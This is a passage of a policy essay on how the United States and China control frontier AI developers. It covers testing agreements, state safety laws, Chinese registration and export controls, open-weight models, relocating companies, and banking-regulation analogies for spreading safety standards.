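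In practice this works like a licence for the most capable closed models, but without some of the protections of a good licensing law, such as public criteria and a right of appeal. It also makes it easier for the government to treat two similar models differently. Anthropic itself wants a law that would let the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process, so the dispute is mostly about how the government uses this power rather than whether it should have it.

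### The accord of September 2026

The testing agreements and the August framework mainly give the government access. The White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, is closer to a safety standard.

According to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the administration's AI task force adopted its charter in October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility".

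The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force and the companies set deadlines for four of its main goals, according to *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026). By 31 December, each company must have an internal team and an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). There is no penalty for missing a deadline, as *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes.

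Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. He ran the SEC from 2017 to 2020, so the accord's main tools will be familiar to him: companies listed in the United States also need internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. But a listed company's auditor checks its accounts against detailed public rules, and the SEC can punish both the company and the auditor. The AI companies must hire their auditors before the standards for internal controls are due. So far, the accord has mostly set up the people and procedures to apply a serious standard, but it could still become one if the standards for internal controls are specific and the auditors publish what they find.

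### California and New York

The strictest legal safety duties for American frontier developers come from the states. California is home to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with most duties falling on those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. The larger developers must:

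- publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it
- publish a report on each new frontier model, including a summary of their risk assessments
- send the state summaries of the risks from using models inside the company
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It lists causes such as help with biological weapons and a model escaping its developer's control. The law also protects employees who report dangers. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

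Under SB 53, a developer writes its own safety framework, and the state can punish it for breaking those rules. This gives legal force to promises that many developers had already made voluntarily, but the law doesn't set a minimum level of safety, so a company with a weak framework can comply fairly easily.

Amendments made New York's RAISE Act similar to California's law. The final law omits an earlier version's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also creates an AI office inside New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

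The Trump administration wants federal law to override, or pre-empt, state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states with burdensome rules. But an executive order can't repeal a state law. In 2026 the White House asked Congress to pre-empt state AI laws, but Congress had not enacted the proposal by July, according to AGORA's database entry *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*.

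If Congress overrides state laws without replacing them, developers will lose their most specific legal safety duties, and the voluntary accord will become much more important. A federal law with similar or stricter duties would hold every American frontier developer to one binding standard and make the accord less important.

### China's registration system and export controls

China has required official approval for public AI services since August 2023. If a generative AI service could influence public opinion, its provider must pass a security assessment and register the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering it to the public in mainland China. The requirement covers almost any general-purpose chatbot. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

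Much of the assessment concerns what a model writes. Providers must prevent content that threatens state power or national unity, and they have duties on discrimination, personal data and copyright. Under technical guidelines from 2024, a provider prepares at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. A chatbot that refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests might pass easily and still give a hacker dangerous help. The rules also exempt research and services that a company doesn't offer to the public in mainland China. A developer can therefore train a model and use it internally without registering it, even though some of the most serious risks could arise at that stage.

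For severe risks, China has relied more on voluntary measures. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments organised by an industry association. They promised to test their models and protect them from theft, much as Western developers had at an international summit in Seoul that May.

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. An exporter would need a licence to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or research papers, and licensing would be simpler for other open-source exports. The ministry says most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one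 of its aims is to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

In the American order, Lutnick treated answering a foreigner's question as an export. The Chinese draft would control the transfer of the technology itself and leave this kind of access alone. China also published its proposed list for a whole industry, while the United States sent a private letter to one company, so Chinese firms had more warning of the rules on this issue than Anthropic did.

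Published rules show only part of Beijing's power. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1% of an important ByteDance subsidiary and gained the right to appoint a director. A fund linked to the internet regulator later took a similar stake in an Alibaba subsidiary. In September 2025 the regulator reportedly told both companies to stop buying a particular Nvidia chip, though no law banned it. A Chinese company would also find it much harder than Anthropic did to challenge the government in court. Beijing can probably make its developers do almost anything technically possible, but outsiders have less evidence of what it asks for.

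### Which uses are most common?

| Measure | Main use | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| US testing agreements | Privileged access | Voluntary agreements |
| Order to Anthropic, June 2026 | Denying access | Yes, until withdrawn |
| Executive Order 14409 and August framework | Privileged access | No |
| White House Accord | Safety duties | No |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Safety duties | Yes, under state law |
| China's registration system | Safety duties, mainly on content | Yes |
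| China's draft export controls | Denying access | Not final, but companies must register exports |

The US federal government has most often sought privileged access. Five major developers have testing agreements with CAISI, and eight companies have agreements with the Pentagon. The executive order and the August framework then made early access the expectation for the most capable closed models. Washington has used direct denial against a frontier model only once, but no other American measure changed so much so quickly. The safety duties in the accord are newer and have no penalties.

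China has most often imposed duties on AI services offered to the public, though these are more about political control and consumer protection than about catastrophic risk. In 2020 it also restricted AI exports by adding recommendation algorithms to its export control list, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok. Privileged access is harder to measure in China, since officials who can informally ask a company for its model have little reason to publish an agreement.

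Other countries can adopt only some of this. Brazil could copy SB 53 almost word for word, and a developer that already publishes a safety framework in California could comply at little extra cost. But Brazil can't copy the August framework without seeing it, and early access for the NSA doesn't give Brazilian officials a model to test.

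## Can developers or models escape their home state's control?

The US government could make Anthropic switch off Fable 5 because the model ran only on computers that Anthropic and its suppliers controlled. The order would have come too late if thousands of people had already downloaded a copy. Banks found ways around their home states' rules decades earlier, and the growth of one of these workarounds was among the reasons the United States and Britain wanted a common bank standard.

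### Dollars in London

In the 1950s, a rule called Regulation Q limited the interest that US banks could pay on deposits. It didn't apply to dollars deposited with a bank in London. These deposits were later called "Eurodollars". Schenk's *The Origins of the Eurodollar Market in London* traces the business to Midland Bank, a British bank that began taking them in mid-1955.

Restrepo-Echavarría and Grittayaphong (2022), in *Bretton Woods and the Growth of the Eurodollar Market*, explain how Midland made it pay. The bank offered 1.875% on 30-day dollar deposits, which was more than American banks could legally offer. It exchanged the dollars for pounds and agreed in advance to buy them back later at a slightly higher price, which added 2.125%:

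cost of borrowing pounds = 1.875% + 2.125% = 4%

The Bank of England's main lending rate was 4.5% at the time, so Midland was getting pounds half a percentage point more cheaply.

British rules also helped the market grow. In 1957 the government restricted lending in pounds to foreigners, and London's banks started lending them dollars instead. The Bank of England did not interfere with this business, according to *Dumb Networks and Smart Capital*, and depositors liked keeping dollars where the American government would find them harder to seize. Schenk considers London's regulatory environment its main advantage over other cities. Between 1964 and 1969 the market grew from $75 billion to $264 billion in 2020 prices.

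The dollars escaped American rules more completely than American banks did. In 1969 the Federal Reserve, as their home supervisor, made American banks hold reserves against money they borrowed from their own foreign branches. It had no similar power over a British bank lending dollars to a French company.

By the 1980s every country with large banks had this problem. *International Competition in Banking and Financial Services*, a 1987 chapter by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, argued that offshore markets made all countries' regulations less effective, because strict national rules drove banks towards unregulated markets and products. If Britain had tightened its rules alone, business could have left London as easily as it had left New York. The chapter suggested that an American and British agreement on capital might be a first step towards a broader one, though it doubted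 that the Basel Committee was the right place to negotiate.

The resulting capital standard was harder to avoid than Regulation Q because it applied to a whole banking group. An American bank could avoid Regulation Q's interest ceiling by taking a deposit in London, but a loan from its London branch needed as much capital as one from New York. Some AI rules likewise apply to a developer wherever it works, while others apply only to a particular service or place.

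### Models that anyone can download

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer withdraw the model, monitor its use or close a user's account. Its home government loses these powers too, because it exercised them through the developer. Users can also remove the model's safeguards, which costs a few thousand dollars of computing, according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's Select Committee on China.

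How much this matters depends on how good the downloadable models are. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds the first day a publicly available closed model matched each open model's score. On 3 December the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and a closed model had first matched its score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model.

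The gap seems to be longer for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page estimates it at six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Zhipu. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government institute's estimate of four to seven months.

| What is compared with the closed frontier | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
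| Best open model, December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Best American open model, December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| Hacking ability, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Hacking ability, August 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Semafor |

All these figures measure the lag from the date of a closed model's public release. Developers often have better models that they haven't released, so the lag behind the true frontier is probably longer.

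The chairmen of the two House committees say it's no longer safe to assume that Chinese models are six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. They cite an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That five-month gap is only slightly shorter than Epoch AI's estimate, but even six months gives governments and companies little time to fix their software. Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

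Some of this ability may have come from closed American models. The chairmen say federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and copy their abilities. If so, a home state can lose control of an ability even when the weights stay secret and the company doesn't move.

### How widely do people use Chinese models?

The House investigation, published on 20 November, looked at three American companies. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) summarises what they told investigators:

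- Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One of them helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts.
- DoorDash, the delivery company, had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It thought replacing one of them could take six months but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.
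- Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding product, on a Moonshot model. The public learned this only because an independent developer worked it out.

Airbnb and DoorDash had no contracts with Chinese developers and had paid them nothing. Trade and spending figures can therefore miss much of this use, and a government trying to measure it would have to ask companies one by one.

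Broader figures also show heavy use of Chinese models, though none covers the whole market. *The ATOM Report* (2026) tracks new models adapted from open ones. The share built on Chinese models rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026, while the EU's share fell to 4%. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) finds that Chinese models made up 60.5% of open-weight use in research papers that each used a single model family.

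OpenRouter, a service that connects software developers to many companies' models, processed 210 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, in the week to 22 November. Six Chinese models handled 111 trillion of them, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). These figures exclude people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) shows that customers still spent nearly three-quarters of their money there on closed models, so they seem to prefer those models for more valuable work.

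Some analysts think open release increases Beijing's power. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that widespread adoption of Chinese systems creates dependence that gives the Communist Party leverage. The House chairmen compare the models to Huawei equipment. American networks bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen add that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's best models.

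This concern is reasonable for future models, since a company that wants the next version needs the developer's cooperation, but it's weaker for models people already have. Beijing can't switch off Airbnb's copy of Qwen, and DoorDash's answers suggest that most uses would be easy to replace. China also can't reliably enforce its rules on political content once a model has been downloaded. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided.

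Host governments still have some power over companies they can identify. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also propose an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product. Criminals would not follow such rules, though Airbnb probably would. In September and October 2026, an attacker broke into several large South Korean financial institutions with a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to public reports the chairmen cite. Neither the Chinese nor the South Korean government could have cut off the attacker's access to a downloaded copy of the model.

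### Moving the company

Manus is the clearest case of an AI company trying to leave its home state. It makes an AI agent that can browse the internet and write reports, so it isn't a frontier developer. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. After raising $75 million in a round led by the American investor Benchmark in May 2025, it closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and reincorporated in Singapore, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). The move also helped it get around American limits on investment in Chinese AI companies.

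Meta bought Manus that December for more than $2 billion. In spring 2026 China's main economic planning agency ordered Meta to undo the purchase on national security grounds, even though the deal had closed and the company was legally Singaporean. Meta complied. It cut Manus off from its data and told staff to stop using the product, while the founders looked for $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). By September the founders were running Manus again, though China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) reports that its final ownership was still unsettled.

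Changing the company's legal home was therefore not enough to escape Beijing's control. Beijing regarded the founders' skills and the technology they had developed in China as Chinese. Meta also earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers, which may have made it reluctant to refuse. A company with fewer ties to China might have had a better chance of resisting, but most companies that started there would still have some.

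The United States can also block foreign takeovers. In 2018 President Trump stopped Broadcom, then based in Singapore, from buying the American chip designer Qualcomm. A frontier developer that tried to move abroad without a foreign buyer would still have to transfer its weights and technical knowledge, and the US government could try to require an export licence for that.

Moving within the United States is easier than leaving the country. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California because the state might block the company's restructuring. OpenAI denied planning to leave. California's attorney general accepted a revised restructuring in October and announced that OpenAI had committed to stay. It's hard to know whether the possibility of a move affected the terms. States have more reason than Washington to worry about such threats,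 because a developer that moves to Texas still has to obey federal law.

### Moving the computers

A developer can also keep its headquarters at home and train or run models abroad. In May 2025, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 announced a very large data centre in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI's managers and most of its staff are still in the United States, so American authorities can order the company to stop a training run in Abu Dhabi much as they could in Texas. California's SB 53 applies to developers based on how much computing power they used to train a model, and its definition does not limit this to computers in California.

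American law reaches the data centre in two other ways. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that a company under US jurisdiction controls, even if it stores the data abroad. Washington also controls exports of advanced chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and a Saudi company, Humain, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. A foreign operator therefore depends on chips that Washington can refuse to supply, a little as offshore dollar banking depends on the American payment system.

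Checking compliance is harder because American officials can't enter a building in Abu Dhabi without the Emirati government's permission. That government could also inspect the machines, cut off their power or seize them. After the bank BCCI collapsed, the Basel Committee said home supervisors should be able to collect information from a bank's foreign offices. Governments have no comparable general agreement for AI data centres, so the United States has to rely on the conditions in its chip licences and on what developers report.

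Chinese developers have used foreign data centres to avoid American rules rather than their own government's. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with 60 hard drives of training data, because their company could rent servers with Nvidia chips there that it couldn't easily buy in China. The trip weakened American control over chips, but the Chinese government could still give the company orders.

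### How much of frontier AI can move?

People who expect home-state control to last point out that frontier training is much harder to move than a bank deposit. A bank could shift a dollar deposit to London with a few bookkeeping entries, but a frontier developer would have to move or replace its chips, its power supply and a few hundred people with rare skills. Most of the computing power is already in the United States, and Chatham House considers access to investment and advanced infrastructure one of the main barriers for smaller countries. Manus could move to Singapore within months partly because it did not have to move a supercomputer.

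This argument is persuasive for training, at least for the next few years. It doesn't apply to a finished model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in early December, has about 1.1 trillion parameters:

size of the file = 1.1 trillion parameters × 1 byte each = 1.1 terabytes

A large model's weights can fit on a portable drive costing about $100. Running such a model well still takes expensive hardware, but cheaper hardware can soon run models that perform as well. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

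### Which standards survive?

Home states have the best chance of enforcing standards for training and security, because these apply while a model is still in a few large, expensive data centers and under the control of a known company. A home state can require a developer to test a model for hacking ability before release, report accidents that happen inside the company and protect the weights from theft. An American developer would still have these duties if it moved some of its computers to Abu Dhabi. Security is especially important because stolen weights are as hard to recall as published ones.

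A training standard may not hold once the model's weights are released. If it only requires developers to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, someone with the weights can cheaply undo that training. A rule against publishing the weights of models with dangerous abilities would last longer.

Standards for use are much weaker, because filters, identity checks and bans on particular users work when people reach a model through its developer, as they did with Fable 5, but fail once people can run a similar model themselves. A host state can still enforce rules on banks, hospitals and large companies. Those rules may cover most ordinary use, but they don't reach the people most likely to do serious harm.

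Even a good training standard protects people only from models made where it applies. An American rule doesn't bind Chinese developers such as Moonshot or Zhipu. If the United States alone kept models with dangerous hacking abilities off the market, current estimates suggest that a Chinese open-weight model could offer similar abilities about half a year later. If both countries enforced the rule, its protection could last much longer, because there are few other places where a developer could train a replacement.

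## Do few developers in few states make AI standards easier to spread?

If the United States and China both enforced a training rule, it would cover nearly every leading model, but it would fail if either country refused to enforce it.

### Two governments and a handful of firms

The United States and China could settle an AI standard between themselves and bring it to a larger group later, as American and British regulators did with bank capital in 1987. Two states form only one pair that could disagree, while the 28 jurisdictions represented on the Basel Committee form 378 (28 × 27 ÷ 2).

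A state can also monitor a concentrated industry more easily because it has fewer companies to watch, as CERRE points out. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine developers, including the best-known ones in the United States and China. By comparison, the Basel Committee's monitoring exercise uses data from 101 banks.

When a developer meets a legal duty through training, the effects also reach customers abroad. OpenAI can train a model once and sell it almost everywhere. If an American rule makes OpenAI train the model to refuse help with biological weapons, a customer in Nairobi gets the same refusals as one in Chicago, and Kenya doesn't need a regulator who understands biological weapons. OpenAI could sell a looser version abroad, but it would gain very little because few paying customers want that kind of help. By contrast, HSBC has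 to follow different generations of the Basel standard in different countries, because each host country writes its own version into law.

Home states can also move quickly. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that six American companies signed the same four-point plan on audits and internal controls after one roundtable with President Trump in September 2026.

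### What one refusal costs

When the United States delayed the final part of Basel III, most other members of the Basel Committee went ahead with the rules on credit risk. Their banks made up a large part of the industry, so the standard still did a lot of good. But if the United States refused an AI standard, the states that adopted it would have at most a quarter of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, and none of the models that have led Epoch AI's index since 2023.

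Each home state also has a reason to refuse. A bank regulator worries that its banks will lose some business under strict rules. The American and Chinese governments worry about business too, but they also expect AI to affect military power, and neither wants to fall behind the other. After discussing AI with other leaders at the G7 summit in June 2026, Trump told reporters that "we have to be careful with it, but we're leading China", according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026).

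When an industry has only a few powerful firms, however, their power is closer to the state's, and the state becomes vulnerable to capture, in which it starts to serve the firms it regulates. Segal adds that the leading developers understand their technology better than regulators do, and could set safety standards that pre-empt or constrain government action. The American government also depends on some of these companies for its own classified work.

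Finally, a host state such as Kenya has little to offer in return, because it has no frontier developer of its own. Segal warns that AI companies could cut weaker states off from models in a dispute over taxes or content rules, so host states may have to worry about keeping access while they ask for better standards.

### An illustration with made-up probabilities

A small model can separate the effect of concentration from the effect of rivalry. It's only an illustration, since nobody knows the real probabilities. Suppose each home state adopts a standard with probability *p*, independently of the others. Each state has a share *s* of the industry, and coverage is the sum of the adopters' shares:

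expected coverage = p × (s₁ + s₂ + …) = p

variance of coverage = p(1 − p) × (s₁² + s₂² + …)

The first result holds because the shares add up to one. The second includes the sum of the squared shares, which is the inverse of the effective number of home states, so variance rises as that number falls.

Take *p* = 0.7 and the shares of AI computing power, with 75% in the United States, 15% in China and the other 10% in a single imaginary state. Compare this with an industry that has eight equal homes:

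standard deviation with three unequal homes = √(0.7 × 0.3 × 0.595) ≈ 0.35

standard deviation with eight equal homes = √(0.7 × 0.3 × 0.125) ≈ 0.16

| | Shares of 75%, 15% and 10% | Eight equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Expected coverage | 70% | 70% |
| Standard deviation | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Chance that every state adopts | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Chance that no state adopts | 0.027 | Under 0.0001 |
| Chance of covering at least 75% | 0.70 | 0.55 |
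| Chance of covering 25% or less | 0.30 | 0.01 |

Concentration doesn't change average coverage, but it makes both very good and very bad results much more likely. Whether this helps depends on the standard. If each developer that follows a rule reduces the risk by a similar amount for its size, the average matters most, and concentration makes little difference. But one uncovered developer could undo most of the benefit of a rule against releasing models that help with biological weapons, so such a rule might need at least 90% coverage. The chance of reaching that is 0.49 in the concentrated industry, where the American and Chinese governments are enough, and 0.06 in the less concentrated one, where all eight governments have to agree.

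### When one state's choice depends on the other's

The model assumes that China's decision doesn't depend on what the United States does, which is clearly wrong. Suppose instead that China usually copies the United States, adopting a standard with probability 0.9 if the United States does and about 0.23 if it doesn't. China's overall chance of adopting is still 0.7, but the chance that both countries adopt rises from 0.49 to 0.63, and the chance that neither does from 0.09 to 0.23. Average coverage is still 70%, but its standard deviation rises to about 40 percentage points.

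Fear of falling behind has a different effect. Suppose each state has a 70% chance of being willing to adopt a standard, but will adopt it only if all the others do. Without the imaginary third state, the United States and China both adopt 49% of the time, and otherwise neither does. Their average coverage therefore falls from 70% to 49%. Eight such states would all adopt only 6% of the time. To match the two states' 49% chance, each of the eight would have to be about 91% likely to be willing.

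So even mutual suspicion is easier to overcome between two states than among eight, if each state is equally willing. But two strategic rivals could be far less willing than eight states that trade with one another and have no enemies in the group. If rivalry cut the willingness of the United States and China from 0.7 to below 0.24, having only two parties would no longer be an advantage (0.24² ≈ 0.7⁸). Much of the disagreement about whether concentration helps is about how willing these two states are.

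Developers already make promises in this conditional form. The Future of Life Institute reports that by the summer of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. Each of these calls depended on other well-resourced companies, including Chinese ones, stopping at the same time under terms everyone could verify. None specified what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Their position may have softened since then. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council in September that his company would slow down.

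### Who would copy an American AI rule?

Simmons's two conditions for finance were whether others gain by copying the dominant centre's rule and how much the centre suffers if they don't. For AI, the answers differ by standard. In the table, the United States is the centre and a Chinese developer is the one that might copy its standards.

| Standard | Does the other developer gain by copying it? | Harm to the United States if it refuses | Closest case in finance |
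|---|---|---|---|
| Protect model weights from theft | Yes, because its own secrets are at risk | Large | Bank capital |
| Publish a safety framework and hire an auditor | A little, if customers or investors ask for it | Small | Accounting rules |
| Share accident reports with foreign governments | No, because reports are embarrassing and may reveal secrets | Small at first sight | Information on securities fraud |
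| Withhold models with dangerous hacking abilities | No, because it could win customers by releasing them | Large | Money laundering |

Simmons's model predicts that rules on protecting weights will spread with little pressure, though some governments may need technical help. Rules on withholding dangerous AI models would be harder to spread. Threats through an international body eventually worked on smaller countries that tolerated money laundering, but threatening China would harm the United States much more and probably achieve less.

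The incentive to copy also looks weaker in AI than in banking. A bank that lends to a foreign bank could lose its own money, so it cares whether the borrower has enough capital. A company that buys a chatbot loses very little if the same model helps a stranger attack a hospital, so it has less reason to pay more for a safe model. Airbnb, DoorDash and many others use Chinese models, and the lack of published safety frameworks doesn't seem to have deterred them.

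Simmons also assumes that the centre keeps its rule even if others refuse, which is a problem for some AI standards. The United States could probably keep requiring audits, but it would find it harder to hold back its best models for long while Chinese developers caught up. A dangerous Chinese or American model would also harm host states, but in Simmons's framework only a dominant centre has the power to pressure others. Harm to Kenya therefore has no effect unless Kenya can persuade Washington or Beijing to act.

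### How safety frameworks spread

The best-documented example of a safety practice spreading between developers is the frontier safety framework, a document in which a company says which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. In May 2024, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to write their own, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts 12 published frameworks by December 2025. By then, California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice had turned parts of the idea into formal expectations.

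The promise spread more widely than the practice. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names the signatories that had not yet published anything, including all three Chinese ones, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Sorting the 20 signatories by home state, and leaving out more limited documents from IBM and Samsung, gives this result:

| Home state | Companies that signed | Published a framework |
|---|---|---|
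| United States | 11 | 9 |
| China | 3 | 0 |
| Other countries | 6 | 3 |

Some parts of the frameworks also spread further than others. All 12 describe safeguards for models in use and some form of accountability, and 11 cover protecting the weights. Nine set out when the company would stop a release, and eight when it would stop developing a model. Simmons's first condition roughly predicts this pattern, since protecting the weights also protects a developer's business, while stopping development gives its rivals time to overtake it. But the frameworks show only what companies have promised, and the Future of Life Institute found that some lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a release.

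American developers have different standards even though they share a home country. In the institute's July 2026 index, Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. The Chinese developers Z.ai (the new name of Zhipu) and Alibaba scored slightly higher than xAI, and DeepSeek also failed. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and one of the index's indicators is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. The exact grades therefore depend partly on the institute's views, but those views would not easily explain the gap between Anthropic and xAI.

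American developers have also copied one another in loosening their rules. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed their bans on military uses. All four also weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels, and some cited what their competitors might do. Other countries copied the American delay to Basel III for a similar reason. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement.

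By contrast, the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek still had no published framework in July 2026. One of the index's seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, runs an AI safety institute in Beijing and would probably have known of one. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, says the three companies' ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than their own initiative. The *AI Safety Index* (2025) had already found that binding rules on labelling AI content and reporting incidents gave Chinese firms a stronger starting point than Western ones on some measures. It also said that Z.ai was developing a plan for existential risk, but the reviewers in July 2026 still criticised the company's "complete passivity" on it.

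Standards could also spread through scientific exchange. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists people from Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese company ByteDance. Researchers can carry a testing method from one company to another without agreement from either government. That could help spread practices that companies already want, but it seems unlikely to make a company hold back a profitable model.

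This record supports the view that concentration makes standards easier to spread in one respect. The Chinese government can change what all Chinese developers do with a single decision, as its labelling rules show. But neither China nor the United States has used this power much against catastrophic risks, and the burdensome practices that developers adopted on their own have been the first to weaken. Concentration seems to help most with standards that the companies don't mind following.

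### What AI executives offered the G7

On 17 June 2026, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, had lunch with AI executives at their summit in Évian, France. Five days earlier, the US government had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its best models. The rival executives all asked for more international coordination, though they described it differently.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a "U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with other democracies. Altman wanted an international forum to agree on testing standards, analyse models' abilities and risks, and help governments cooperate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested cooperation on access to frontier models, on the threats of cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and on a chip trade that excluded China, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for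 a US-led AI coalition*. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead. He compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs talk global standards at G7*.

OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that such standards could be a pathway to "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models". Countries that join in setting standards would keep their access to American models, which reverses the exchange that host states offer foreign banks. After the order against Anthropic, other governments had good reason to want this arrangement, but it gives them little power over what the standards contain.

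Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, argues in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) that the G7 should accept the offer with changes. He says the companies mainly want to avoid different rules in different countries, which is a legitimate business concern but "obviously self-serving". In his view, purely technical standards would solve the companies' problem and let governments appear to be doing something. He wants governments and civil society to take part, and the standards to cover how companies behave, including whether they give competitors fair access to computing power. He also wants governments to enforce the standards, because he considers a voluntary standard only a suggestion.

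Wheeler uses the Financial Action Task Force and the Basel Committee as models. The Basel Committee dates from 1974, although he says the G7 created it after the 2008 crisis. It took more than a decade to agree on its first capital standard. The comparison is still useful, since national regulators made the Basel rules binding on their own banks. But it also suggests that enforcing AI standards would depend almost entirely on the US government, because the other G7 members have hardly any frontier developers.

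China's absence is an even bigger problem. Japan joined the 1988 bank Accord partly to keep its access to New York and London. If the United States and its partners refuse to sell China chips whatever it does, Beijing has no similar reason to adopt their safety rules. A reasonable argument for excluding China anyway is that, with fewer chips, its developers might fall further behind, which would let the United States be more careful with its own models. But a standard that covers only democracies would leave out the best open-weight models, which are Chinese and only a few months behind.

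### From a global forum to a three-company plan

The Évian summit produced no binding commitments. According to Tanner and colleagues, the leaders adopted nine declarations, none of which mentioned the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's existing system of voluntary reporting by developers. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, said he expected progress within weeks on wider access to American models. The G7 Research Group also notes reports of a US-led coalition built around a "trusted partner" programme. Both developments concern access to the models more than how developers should make them safe.

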